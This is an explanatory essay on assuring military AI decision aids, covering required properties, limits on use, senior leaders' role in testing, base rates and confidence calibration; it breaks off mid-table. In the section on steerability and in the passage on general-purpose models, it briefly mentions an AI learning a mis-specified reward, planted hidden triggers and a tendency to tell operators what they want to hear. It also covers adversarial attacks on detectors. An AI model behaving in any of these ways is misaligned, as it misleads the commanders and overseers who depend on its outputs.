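# Assurance measures for military AI: required properties, limits on use, and senior leaders in testing

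## Military decisions, AI decision aids and the three measures

An AI decision support system is software that uses AI to gather information, present it and recommend actions to people who make military decisions. A person still gives the order, but may have little other information to go on, and a software fault can produce bad advice that looks exactly like good advice. Before a military relies on such a system, it needs assurance, which is justified confidence, based on evidence, that the system will behave as required in its intended use.

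Hoffman and Kim (2023), in *Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage*, proposed three measures to manage the risk. Militaries should define the properties a system must have, limit what they use it for, and involve senior decision-makers in its development and testing. These are the commanders, top officials and political leaders who will act on the system's output or answer for its use. Hoffman and Kim wrote for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, and were thinking mainly of a crisis between the United States and China, but their reasoning applies to any headquarters that takes advice from software.

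### How a headquarters reaches a decision

In a large force, staff officers who specialise in intelligence, operations, supply and other fields read the raw reports so that the commander does not have to read them all. Under the U.S. Army's *ADP 5-0* (2012, since replaced), the commander drives the operations process, and the staff helps the commander to understand the situation, make decisions and carry them out.

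Staff officers first collect reports on the enemy, the ground, the weather and their own units, and each section interprets them for its own field. The staff then drafts several candidate plans, called courses of action, compares them and recommends one. The commander picks a plan or sends the staff back to work, and the staff writes the order. Once units begin to move, commander and staff keep assessing the results and amend the plan through short orders that change an earlier one, which the U.S. Army's *FM 3-0* (2022) calls fragmentary orders. The Center for Army Lessons Learned warns that when a staff does not know the planning steps well, mistakes in the early steps cause more and more trouble later. For example, a wrong figure for enemy strength becomes much harder to correct once three draft plans depend on it.

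Planning air strikes shows how much labour this takes. US doctrine allows 72 hours from the commander's guidance to the start of the flying day, and *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) breaks down that time. Planners spend about 12 hours turning guidance into a directive and 24 developing and ranking targets. Matching weapons and aircraft to the targets takes another 30, partly at the same time. Writing the air tasking order takes six more. The order lists every mission for a 24-hour period, down to call signs, radio frequencies and refuelling times, and planners finish it 12 hours before the flying day starts. Much of the work on targets happens in spreadsheets and slides, and the copies at different commands stop matching. A planner with an old copy may send aircraft against something that a colleague has already moved to the no-strike list. During the 2003 invasion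 of Iraq, one of the two authors repeatedly saw General Tommy Franks grow frustrated at waiting three or four days to hit targets that had suddenly become urgent.

So the process that AI would change is already slow and already makes mistakes, some of them lethal. That is much of the attraction.

### What an AI decision support system does

Militaries have used computers to support decisions since the 1970s. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) describes the early systems as intricate decision trees, which developers improved by adding more knowledge of the subject. With machine learning, developers now expose a system to large amounts of data, and it learns patterns that it uses to produce recommendations. An engineer can trace a bad answer from a decision tree to the branch that produced it, but there may be no such branch to find when the answer comes from a learned pattern.

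The literature has no agreed definition of the newer systems. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco define them by six functions: ingest, generate, enable, automate, share and interface. One of their two case studies, supplying artillery units with ammunition, illustrates all six. Nobody has yet built the tool they describe, which they sketch as an extension of the Maven Smart System, a US targeting aid. Maven grew from a rough first trial in one Army corps in 2020, and press reports have since linked it to the pace of American strikes on Iran.

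The tool would first *ingest* data on stocks at each artillery unit and depot, planned fire missions, available trucks and crews, road conditions and threats along the roads. It would link these data in a single, continuously updated knowledge base and use it to *generate* information suited to each user. A supply planner, for example, would get a list of the units likely to run short first, with options for resupplying them. The tool would also *enable* planners to build their own displays, such as a map showing units with less than a day's shells and the roads still open.

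Next it would *automate* the paperwork by updating a draft ammunition order minute by minute, ready for a commander to review and send. It would *share* the same information with the supply point, the transport crews and the commanders whose ground the convoy must cross, leaving out anything a recipient isn't cleared to see. And it would *interface* with existing Army systems, such as the one that controls artillery fire, so that nobody has to retype figures between them.

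Suppose one unit's stock figure is a day old, which is plausible because the Army's supply reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. Once the old figure enters the knowledge base, the ranking puts the unit near the bottom of the list, the planner's map shows it as well stocked, and the draft order leaves it out. Everyone sees the same error, so there is no discrepancy between screens that might prompt someone to call the unit. A missing fact can do similar damage. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe a scheduling tool that finds two suitable aircraft and two available pilots for a mission but has no record of whether those pilots are qualified to use the weapon.

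The two authors advocate these systems and say that a single shared store would remove many copying and version-control errors. They also list the risk that officers will check less because they assume the software has already cross-checked everything. Both effects are plausible, and which is larger will depend on the system and the staff using it.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways note in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the main policy on lethal autonomy at the US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. They argue that this software lacks scrutiny because people wrongly presume that a human remains in control.

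### Trading one uncertainty for another

According to Hoffman and Kim, leaders want AI to reduce their uncertainty about what is happening on the battlefield, what an adversary intends and can do, and whether their own forces could withstand an attack. But relying on AI creates a new uncertainty about how likely the software is to fail and what will follow if it does.

No software, however good, will remove all of the original uncertainty. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, quote a Russian statement about using AI for "eliminating uncertainty in situation assessment". They counter that enough tosses will show that a fair coin lands heads half the time, but no number of tosses will show how the next one will land. An opponent's next move is at least as hard to predict, and nobody has clean measurements of the factors it depends on.

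The added uncertainty arises because the systems make predictions from patterns in data. There is always some chance of a wrong or bizarre output, and that chance rises when the situation differs from the data. Engineers can harden a system against a particular failure, but Hoffman and Kim observe that the available techniques tend to reduce performance elsewhere and may make a different problem worse. Hoffman's earlier CSET paper, *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition* (2021), described the same difficulty in computer security. Researchers kept finding that a system adapted to resist one form of deception was open to another, and they had found no defence that worked against all of them.

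The exchange can still be worthwhile. A forecast that fails one time in twenty may be far better than the guess it replaces, and a staff that knows the failure rate can plan around it. Problems arise when the staff does not know the rate, or knows it only for conditions unlike the ones it faces.

### Three routes from failure to escalation

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, whether intended or not. Hoffman and Kim describe three ways a technical failure could lead to escalation, and label each by what the people involved meant to do. The scenarios below are invented.

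In accidental escalation nobody intended the harmful act. The danger here comes from offensive operations that use AI or that interfere with an opponent's AI. Suppose a navy wants to slip a submarine through a strait and feeds false signals to the tool its opponent uses to sort radar and sonar contacts. The attackers expect the tool to overlook the submarine. Instead it starts to label fishing boats as missile craft, and a patrol ship sinks two of them. The attackers had no way to rehearse on the real system. An article in War on the Rocks makes the same point about offensive cyber operations in general: the target networks are so complex and interconnected that the effects are always uncertain. Malware meant for conventional weapons could even spread into systems connected with nuclear ones, a possibility that *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* raises. (As that title suggests, writers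 do not all draw the line between accidental and inadvertent in the same place.)

Inadvertent escalation starts when a leader acts deliberately but does not foresee how the other side will interpret the act. Bad information can prompt such an act, and Hoffman and Kim trace that information to systems that are insecure, poorly trained or applied to the wrong kind of problem. Suppose a warning system has been trained on ten years of a neighbour's military exercises. After an earthquake, the neighbour moves fuel and field hospitals towards the border. The training data includes no earthquakes, so the system rates an attack as likely. As a precaution, the president orders missile launchers out of their bases. The neighbour's analysts see the launchers leave and conclude that a strike is coming.

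Time pressure makes this worse. The S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore (RSIS, 2026) points out that warnings often arrive before anyone fully understands them, and that governments feel pressure to take precautions in the meantime. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania imagines an AI alert about Russian tanks crossing the Suwalki Gap, the strip of land between Poland and Lithuania. With minutes to respond, commanders could not realistically verify the alert and might rely entirely on the system's judgment.

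Leaders may deliberately escalate a conflict after discovering that someone has tampered with a system. Suppose that during a standoff, technicians find that an intruder has had access for months to the software that allocates a country's air defences. They cannot tell what the intruder changed. Even if the software is working perfectly, leaders who no longer trust their defences and believe that war is close may decide to strike while they still can.

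*Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) reports that studies using observational data, surveys and simulations find little correlation between cyber attacks and escalation, although analysts worry most about a state discovering an intrusion into its nuclear command networks during a crisis. The usual explanation for the weak correlation is that most cyber attacks do too little damage to matter. This is fairly reassuring about everyday hacking, but less so about intrusions into systems a country needs to survive the start of a war.

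The nearest cases of accidents and false warnings involve older technology. *Time to Act* (2023), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes three. In March 2022 an Indian BrahMos missile landed in Pakistan by what India described as an accident. Later that year a missile of uncertain origin exploded in the Polish village of Przewodów, and some feared that NATO might end up at war. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported that the United States had launched five missiles. None of the three incidents led to retaliation, and in 1983 that was because people waited long enough to find out that the alarm was false.

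It is harder to say whether they would wait, or be believed afterwards, if AI were involved. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites Meserole's warning that if another state read a military AI accident as aggression, the situation would be exceedingly difficult to de-escalate. The paper adds that AI models fail in unpredictable ways that are hard to explain simply. This matters because a government trying to calm a rival needs to explain what happened, preferably briefly.

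Writing about nuclear escalation, Horowitz (2026) observes that pessimists generally make strong negative assumptions about how uncertainty will shape weapons and doctrine. Under other assumptions, the added risk could make leaders more careful about where they use algorithms and where they use people. This is a fair objection, and the evidence so far cannot settle it because both sides are reasoning from assumptions about how leaders will behave. But leaders who do not know how a system fails have no particular reason to be careful with it, and the three measures are largely an attempt to give them one.

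### The three measures and what they need from each other

Hoffman and Kim accept that nobody can guarantee how a probabilistic system will behave. They ask militaries to design both the software and the decision process around it so that failures happen less often and do less damage.

Defining required properties is the measure closest to engineering. A required property is a measurable quality that a system must show under stated conditions before anyone may use it. Hoffman and Kim want these properties to be specific to the mission. They mention confidence metrics (the system's estimates of how likely its outputs are to be correct) and safeguards that detect tampering or unplanned behaviour. The ammunition tool, for example, might have to identify nine in ten of the units that will run short within a day, even when a fifth of the supply reports are missing.

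Limiting use means giving AI narrow questions that suit it and leaving others to people. Hoffman and Kim's main example of the latter is what an adversary intends, and they suggest that militaries consider ruling AI out of some areas altogether. A military can write these limits into a concept of employment, the document that sets out who will use a system, for what, and with which checks. The ammunition tool might draft delivery orders, but the commander would decide who goes short when shells are scarce, because that depends on which attack matters most.

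The remaining measure is to involve senior decision-makers as much as possible in development, testing and evaluation, and to teach them the strengths and flaws of AI so that they can recognise a failure. The idea should be familiar to officers. *Military Decision-Making Process*, a U.S. Army planning handbook, states that planning works only if the commander takes part.

These leaders would take part in test and evaluation, which means measuring what a system does and judging whether that is good enough for its mission. In developmental testing, which takes place during design, engineers look for faults and check the system against its specification. They might run the ammunition tool on old records whose outcome they know, then delete a fifth of the reports and run it again. In operational testing, real users try the system on a realistic mission to see whether it works in practice. For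 example, a tired supply staff might use the tool in a scenario where the radios are failing and the enemy is shelling the road.

The measures depend on one another. A limit such as "use only in suitable terrain" is guesswork unless testing has shown where the system works. Probasco and colleagues give the example of software that finds flooded buildings in overhead images. A model trained on images of Houston may not perform well on images of Russia or Germany, where the landscape looks quite different. They conclude that developers should test a system under varied operating conditions (the range of places, data, opponents and workloads it is meant to handle) and then tell users where it performs well and badly.

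The required properties also depend on the intended use, so the people who write them have to know that use first. An error rate that is harmless in a tool for drafting delivery orders could be disastrous in one for missile warning. Leaders then have to respect both the properties and the limits on use. A general who has seen the software only in successful demonstrations may be tempted to ignore a written limit in a crisis. One who has seen it leave a unit off the list because of a day-old report has a reason to telephone and check.

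A military cannot close every gap by securing its own systems. In the deliberate route, the discovery of tampering sets off the panic. A safeguard that detects tampering is plainly worth having, but it helps only if leaders also know what still works without the compromised system and have practised working without it. In the accidental route, the damage may come from an opponent's interference, which domestic testing cannot prevent. Hoffman and Kim therefore also propose that the United States explain the safeguards on its own systems, work with other countries on technical ones, commit to restraint in offensive operations that use or target AI where the risk of escalation is significant, and encourage China to take similar precautions.

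## Writing the properties an AI system must have

In February 2020 the US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI, which an advisory panel called the Defense Innovation Board had spent 15 months developing. They apply in and out of combat. The Department of Defense's announcement, *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, sums up each in a word:

- *Responsible*: personnel exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for how they develop, deploy and use AI.
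- *Equitable*: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- *Traceable*: the relevant people have an appropriate understanding of the technology, and its methods, data sources and design are open to audit.
- *Reliable*: each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life.
- *Governable*: the department can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and can switch off a system that misbehaves.

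It would be hard to fail a system on most of these. How much judgment is appropriate? How much bias may remain once the department has taken its deliberate steps? Five years later the department's own test office had no settled answer. In the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), the office warns that expressing the principles as testable quantities will be challenging, because good metrics for them are not well established. (Its chapter on requirements lists only four of the five and leaves out "equitable".)

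"Reliable" is a partial exception. The test office interprets it as requiring every system to have a concept of employment with defined uses, so a system with no written uses clearly violates it. But the principle sets no standard for how well the system must work in those uses.

Later policy has changed the vocabulary without solving this problem. Defense One (2026) reported that a department strategy of January 2026 addressed "responsible AI" under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". In the strategy, department head Pete Hegseth ordered benchmarks for "model objectivity" as a primary criterion for buying AI. A critic quoted in the R Street Institute's *Tech leader* asks what objectivity means when a system assesses an adversary's intentions or recommends which targets to put first. The question is fair, because testers can check an answer about a missile's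 range against a known figure but have no such reference for a rival leader's intentions.

### Four definitions and what they leave open

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, goes further than the principles. It requires national security agencies to ensure that all AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines each of these terms.

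The memorandum defines reliability as the ability "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions", so someone else has to supply the requirement, the list of failures and the conditions. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from NIST, the US standards agency, quotes an international standard that has nearly the same wording but adds "for a given time interval". Without that interval, the memorandum's definition does not settle whether a tool was reliable if it worked for the first week of a campaign and then failed as the opponent learned to disguise its vehicles.

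Robustness is the ability to "maintain a level of performance" in varied circumstances, including those outside the intended operating conditions. The standard NIST quotes uses "its level" instead, which suggests that the system must perform as well as it did before. "A level" could mean any level, so a detector that falls from finding 95% of launchers to finding 40% arguably still meets the definition. The looser wording may be more realistic, since few learned systems perform equally well on unfamiliar data, but it requires someone to specify how much loss is tolerable and in which circumstances.

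Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues a given set of objectives. It is probably the hardest of the four properties to measure, because testers mostly see outputs. In an example from Rosen and Anderson-Samways, overseers accidentally reward the wrong thing in training, and the system learns to put low-value targets first because they are easy to confirm. Nobody would notice the error if the high-value targets in the test set were also the easiest to confirm. The definition gives no measure of how closely behaviour must follow the objectives.

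Controllability is the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action as needed. This definition does not specify who must act or how quickly. An operator who needs ten minutes to spot and withdraw a bad recommendation can control a supply tool, but not a missile-warning tool whose users must act within five. The Department of Defense test office adds that a human monitor must remain effective when overloaded, tired or bored, so a requirement for control should also state the monitor's workload.

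Vinh Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, calls the four-part standard "precise" in Nguyen and Horowitz, *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Nguyen also observes that a standard is only as good as the means to verify it. Britain's reliability principle, which the Centre for Military Ethics reproduces in *The UK's AI Principles*, has a similar gap. It asks for performance "within acceptable performance parameters" and for regular review of those parameters, but does not set any.

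A presidential memorandum still shouldn't specify numbers, because it covers every agency and the right numbers depend on the use. People who know each use have to set them.

### Six things to write down

A requirement that a system can fail needs a mission, a task, a measure, a threshold, a set of operating conditions and a required behaviour outside those conditions. Suppose an air force wants an aid that flags mobile missile launchers in satellite images. A first draft might look like this:

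| Part | Draft entry for the launcher aid |
|---|---|
| Mission | Keep aircraft away from missile launchers during a campaign |
| Task | Flag every object that may be a launcher, for an analyst to check before planners draw the day's routes |
| Measure | Share of launchers flagged, and share of other objects flagged by mistake |
| Threshold | At least 95% of launchers, and at most 0.1% of other objects |
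| Operating conditions | Daylight images from two named satellites, taken from nearly overhead, over desert and farmland, with up to a fifth of the ground under cloud |
| Behaviour outside them | Mark the image "not assessed" and send it to an analyst |

Each line prevents an inadequate aid from passing. Without the task, a developer could count a launcher as found even if the flag arrived after take-off. An aid that flagged everything could also pass if the second measure were left out.

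An Air Force experiment shows why the operating conditions matter. In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson described an experimental target-recognition program, as Defense One reported in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said that with the second sensor's data the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although its own confidence was 90%.

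This is one officer's summary of one test, with no sample size. The angle and the number of missiles also changed together, so the account does not show which change hurt performance. Even so, the requirement "recognises surface-to-surface missiles" would have covered both sensors and given users no warning. If the requirement had stated the angle, users would have known that the second sensor fell outside the specification.

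Widening the conditions is not always possible. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator whose work Defense One cites, traces this kind of brittleness to training data with too many images from one vantage point. An air force cannot photograph more Chinese or Russian missiles the way a carmaker can photograph more pedestrians, so the entry under operating conditions will sometimes have to be narrow.

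The last line of the table is easy to forget because it concerns situations that nobody planned for. NIST makes it part of robustness: in an unexpected setting, a system should behave in ways that minimise harm to people, as well as trying to perform. For the launcher aid, an image marked "not assessed" costs an analyst a few minutes, whereas an unmarked image with no flags looks like safe airspace. (This depends on software that can recognise an unfamiliar image, one of the safeguards that the next section takes up.)

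### What makes a requirement testable

The Department of Defense guidebook sets two conditions for a testable requirement. A test must be possible in principle, and testers must be able to carry it out in practice at a price the programme can afford. The requirement "finds launchers in all weathers" fails the first condition because nobody can list all weathers.

The conditions in a requirement cause more trouble with AI than with older software. Small changes in conditions can produce large changes in results, so testers have to sample the conditions much more densely. If each image is an independent trial, the aid must detect 59 launchers without a miss before testers can be 95% confident that it detects at least 95% of them. If the requirement must hold separately for five kinds of terrain, three viewing angles and two seasons, there are 30 combinations, and testers need 1,770 images of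 launchers. Raising the required detection rate to 99% increases the total to 8,970. Officials who raise a threshold or add a season to the conditions therefore also increase the amount of test data needed.

The test office also insists that AI is a design choice and should not be a requirement. A useless program can meet the requirement "uses AI to find launchers". If the requirement instead states the result the system must achieve, engineers can compare machine learning with conventional software, including what each would cost to test.

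Comparisons with people can also make a requirement hard to test, even when it sounds clear. If a system must detect "targets as well as humans", the test office needs to know whether that means the best human or the average one, and whether it refers to peak or average performance. It could also mean that the system is less likely to perform badly. People vary from one another and from hour to hour, while software varies because it is sensitive to small changes in its surroundings.

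A National Academies report for the Air Force supports the opposite view because it expects, surely correctly, that users will judge an AI system against how well things worked before it arrived. The two positions are compatible if someone first measures how well the old way of working performs and expresses the result as a number. Suppose 12 analysts at the end of a normal shift find 88% of the launchers in a fixed set of images. The requirement can then be that the AI aid finds at least 88% on the same set, so nobody has to argue about which human is the standard.

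US requirements often give two values for a measure: a threshold, which is the minimum acceptable, and an objective, which is the level the military would like. The test office expects that knowing more about an AI system's performance will let officials accept a shortfall on one measure in return for a surplus on another, if the mission still succeeds. This is sensible, but it could also let officials approve a system that has failed. It would be safer to agree before testing which measures officials may trade.

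The guidebook's chapter was written around the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, the process for approving the US armed services' requirements, which the Department of Defense has since scrapped. In a memorandum titled *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities*, the department ordered officials to start dismantling the process immediately. Bertuca (2026) reported in *Pentagon begins sweeping overhaul of joint requirements process* that a replacement was formally in place by the end of January 2026 and gave the services more authority.

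The advice on testability still applies fairly well after the change. Under the old process, every programme had to address six standard matters, such as survivability, energy use and exportability, and the test office expected AI to make little difference to most of them. The office thought the difficulty lay in the requirements specific to each system. The services now write more of those requirements, so their staffs' ability to write them matters more.

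### Why thresholds depend on base rates

Suppose that 1 in every 1,000 objects in the launcher aid's images is a launcher, a proportion called the base rate. The aid detects 95% of launchers and raises a false alarm on 1% of everything else, which sounds good.

If an analyst runs the aid on 100,000 objects, 100 of which are launchers, it flags 95 of the launchers. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 other objects, which include lorries, cranes and farm machinery. Of the 1,094 flags the analyst receives, 95 are correct, or about 9%.

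In general, if *p* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

share of flags that are correct = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

When the objects are rare, the share of flags that are correct depends far more on the false-alarm rate than on the detection rate. Perfect detection would add only five correct flags and leave the share at about 9%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would leave about 100 false alarms, and roughly half of the flags would be correct. For nine flags in ten to be correct, the rate would have to fall to about 0.01%.

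Overall accuracy, the figure most likely to appear in a sales presentation, is misleading here. The aid classifies 99.0% of the objects correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would classify 99.9% correctly. That program would therefore meet a requirement for 99.5% accuracy, and the aid would not.

The base rate also changes with where people point the satellite. The table gives the share of correct flags when detection stays at 95%:

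| Launchers among objects | False alarms 1% | False alarms 0.1% | False alarms 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 91% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 49% | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 9% | 49% |

A team that tries the aid around a known missile base, where one object in ten is a launcher, will find that nine in ten of its flags are correct, and may recommend it. But if a team then uses the same software to search a whole province, where launchers are much rarer, almost every flag will be wrong.

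Cannaday, Davis and colleagues (2020) at the University of Missouri met this problem with real images. In *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites*, they trained a detector on 101 Chinese missile sites, with four images of nearby ground for every image of a site. In cross-validation, it found 99% of the sites and wrongly flagged only about 0.2% of the other images. They then scanned some 90,000 square kilometres of south-eastern China that contained 16 known sites. The detector found all 16 but also flagged 338 places that were not missile sites, so fewer than 5% of its candidates were correct.

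The team then trained more detectors to look for parts of a site, such as launch pads, missiles and launch vehicles, and used them to check each candidate. One combination of detectors kept all 16 sites and cut the false alarms to 39, so 29% of its candidates were correct. Another cut the false alarms to 11, so 58% of its candidates were correct, but it missed one site. The researchers tried more than 200 combinations on the same 16 sites, so the best results probably overstate the method's accuracy somewhat.

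Which version is best depends on how the output is used. For people planning flight paths, a missed site could mean losing an aircraft and its crew, so 39 false alarms are acceptable if the system finds all 16 sites. Even the original 338 might be tolerable. In an earlier study of the same area, which Cannaday and colleagues cite, people reviewed about 2,100 candidate locations in an average of 42 minutes, 81 times faster than a traditional visual search. At that pace, 354 candidates would take about seven minutes. But if the output went straight into a list of targets, even the 58% version would be unacceptable, because 11 of its 26 locations are wrong.

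The threshold has to come from the mission. The simplest way to set the false-alarm rate is to work backwards from the number of flags analysts can check. Suppose the air force's images contain 100,000 objects a day and its analysts can properly check 200 flags. About 95 of those will be correct, which leaves room for roughly 105 false ones and gives the false-alarm rate of about 0.1% in the draft requirement. If the analysts could check 1,100 flags, the original 1% would have been low enough. The detection threshold comes from a separate judgment about how much harm a missed launcher would do.

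A good requirement also states the base rate it assumes, so that people know to recalculate when they move the aid to a new area. Otherwise, analysts may not realise that the rate has changed until their review queue grows. Cannaday and colleagues calculate that a detector with 99% accuracy would make about 88,000 errors over 10,000 square kilometres, and they warn that large numbers of errors soon tire reviewers and make them dislike the software.

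### When required properties compete

The launcher aid's two thresholds already conflict. Engineers can usually catch more launchers by letting the aid flag less certain objects, but then it flags more lorries too. Robustness and accuracy can conflict in a similar way, the problem Hoffman and Kim raised in general terms in their CSET brief.

In *LipSSD*, Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) rebuilt a common object detector so that a small change to an image could cause only a limited change in how it classified objects. They then attacked the original and rebuilt versions with tiny image alterations calculated to make a detector fail. They scored each version from 0 to 100, with higher scores for finding more of the objects and reporting fewer that weren't there.

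On a standard collection of photographs with 20 kinds of object, the original detector scored 78.7 on ordinary images and the rebuilt one only 56.6. Under six kinds of attack, the original scored between 0 and 2.6, and the rebuilt one between 16.6 and 52. The drop on ordinary images was much smaller for street scenes, from 79.8 to 76.8, and for simulated views of runways, from 95.1 to 94.8. The rebuilt detector also did far better under attack on both of these sets, although its scores under attack on the runway images never reached 50.

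How much accuracy a detector loses when it is made robust therefore depends on the task, and these results don't show how much an air force would lose on images of missile launchers. Lébé and colleagues also show that a single training setting controls how much accuracy a detector trades for robustness. An engineer without guidance may well choose the setting that looks best on ordinary images, since those are the ones available. The better choice depends on how likely the opponent is to tamper with what the sensor sees, and intelligence officers know more about that than engineers do.

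Sometimes a design avoids one drawback by accepting another. The detector in *AdROD* (2026), meant for self-driving cars, resists attacks while staying about as accurate on ordinary images as the unmodified model. Its always-on version runs a group of models continuously, which takes roughly 13 times the baseline computing load, and it processes only 5.4 frames a second on a computer small enough for a vehicle. That speed would be fine for satellite images that an analyst will open in the morning, but it might be far too slow for a drone following a lorry through traffic.

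The choice of design should also account for testing. The Department of Defense test office points out that the design with the best expected performance may also take much more time and money to test. A slightly worse detector may be the better buy if the staff knows its limits.

Measurement can show how large a trade-off is, but NIST stresses that it cannot show how to settle it, because that depends on what matters in the particular setting. So the people who write the requirements should rank them and, in case the launcher aid cannot meet all its thresholds at once, state which one to relax. Otherwise the developer will decide, probably without telling anyone.

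### Models with no fixed mission

The launcher aid has one task, but a general-purpose language model can summarise reports, translate intercepted messages, write software and suggest plans, often for the same officer. One could object that such a model has no mission against which to specify its properties.

The objection has some merit, because official policy has aims that can conflict. The White House wants agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals without delay", but it also wants the AI they choose to be "optimized for their intended use". The Department of Defense test office left the testing of generative AI for later editions of its guidebook. Meanwhile, according to Rosen and Anderson-Samways, Anthropic's model Claude has reportedly become part of the Maven targeting system.

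The usual reply is that a military can specify each use separately, even if it cannot specify the model. For summarising overnight reports, the measure might be the share of places, times and casualty figures carried over correctly, with a threshold of 99.5%. The conditions might be English-language reports of up to 20 pages, and the software would show the original of anything else. Translating intercepted messages would need a different measure, a lower threshold and a list of languages. The 2020 principle on reliability already requires something close to this with its "explicit, well-defined uses".

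The approach also helps staff identify uses they should be wary of, because they will be unable to write a requirement for some of them. Suppose the staff wants the model to judge which of three plans an enemy commander fears most. Nobody can set a threshold because nobody can say what a correct answer would look like.

But the reply doesn't cover unlisted uses, and people can type anything into a general-purpose model. An officer who has just received an approved summary can then ask which bridge to destroy, and the 99.5% figure doesn't apply to that answer. Separate specifications work only if the software, or a rule that people actually follow, keeps them to the listed uses.

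Some faults also lie in the model itself and carry over to every use. Rosen and Anderson-Samways give as examples hidden behaviour planted by an attacker and a tendency to tell operators what they want to hear. Fifty separate specifications could all miss the same planted trigger. They therefore want department-wide standards of reliability and monitorability for the systems the department buys. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, proposes standard safety thresholds at purchase and benchmarking throughout a model's life. Such general standards can provide a base for the specifications for each use, but they cannot replace them because, like a memorandum, they cannot contain the right detection rate for each use.

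Replacing models frequently also adds to the testing burden. Courtney's *The AI Acquisition Nexus* describes a 30-day "AI Model Parity" requirement that Hegseth imposed in January 2026 as part of a drive to adopt AI at wartime speed. A requirement written for a use still applies when the model changes, which is a good argument for writing it that way, but the tests must be repeated because their results describe the old model. A headquarters with 40 approved uses and a new model every month would have to run 480 sets of tests a year. Automatic scoring might make that manageable for summaries and translations. Where experts must mark the answers, the headquarters will have to approve fewer uses, change models less often or rely on a model that nobody has tested for the job.

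## Confidence scores and safeguards that detect failure

A requirement that a system find 95% of launchers describes its performance over thousands of images. An analyst looking at one image cannot use the requirement to tell whether the system has failed on that image. Among the properties Hoffman and Kim propose in their CSET brief, confidence metrics and safeguards that detect tampering or emergent behaviour could help with individual cases. Emergent behaviour is behaviour that nobody designed and that appears only when a system's parts interact with each other or with the system's users.

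### What a confidence score should mean

Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated tool rates 100 reports at 90%, about 90 of them should be correct. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) defines perfect calibration as Pr(*Z* = 1 | *C*) = *C*, where *C* is the stated confidence and *Z* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

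Testers often measure how far a system falls short with the expected calibration error. They group the outputs by stated confidence and take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, ignoring its sign. Then they average the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

expected calibration error = sum over all groups of (*n* / *N*) × |*c* − *a*|

Here *n* is the number of outputs in the group, *N* is the total number of outputs, *c* is the group's average confidence, and *a* is the share of the group's outputs that are correct.

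Suppose a tool rates 1,000 reports of enemy movements. It gives 600 of them a confidence of 90%, and 480 of those (80%) are right. It gives the other 400 a confidence of 60%, and 240 of those (60%) are right. The error is

(0.6 × |0.90 − 0.80|) + (0.4 × |0.60 − 0.60|) = 0.06 + 0 = 0.06.

The entire error of 0.06 comes from the 600 reports rated at 90%, which a busy staff is most likely to pass on unchecked. Those reports contain 120 mistakes, while a staff that believed the score would expect 60.

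Besides being well calibrated, a useful confidence score must discriminate, which means giving higher values to correct outputs than to wrong ones. The tool is right about 720 of the 1,000 reports. If it gave every report a confidence of 72%, its calibration error would be zero, but nobody could use the score to tell which outputs were correct.

The Brier score reflects both. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the tool was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. The original tool scores 0.198, and the one that always states 72% scores slightly worse, at 0.202. If engineers corrected the original tool's 90% ratings to 80%, it would score 0.192.

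The expected calibration error also depends on how testers group the ratings, as ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues note in *ConfidenceBench* (2026). Suppose a tool gives equal numbers of 85% and 95% ratings, but its 85% ratings are right 95% of the time and its 95% ratings are right 85% of the time. The error is zero if testers use a single group from 80% to 100%, but 0.10 if they put the two ratings in separate groups.

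Averaging over different conditions can hide more serious faults. Of the 600 reports rated at 90%, perhaps half came from clear days and were right 95% of the time, and half came from cloudy days and were right 65% of the time. The overall error is still 0.06, but on cloudy days the score is 25 points too high. Calibration requirements should therefore apply to each main operating condition separately.

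### Referring doubtful cases to a person

A headquarters can use a confidence score to decide which outputs a person needs to check. It sets a threshold, accepts the software's answers that score above it and refers those below it to a person. The table shows how this works for another invented tool, which is perfectly calibrated and handles 1,000 reports. The tool rates 300 of them at 99%, 200 at 95%, 200 at 90%, 200 at 75% and 100 at 60%.

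| Lowest score accepted | Reports the software handles | Reports referred to a person | Errors in what the software handles |
|---|---|---|---|
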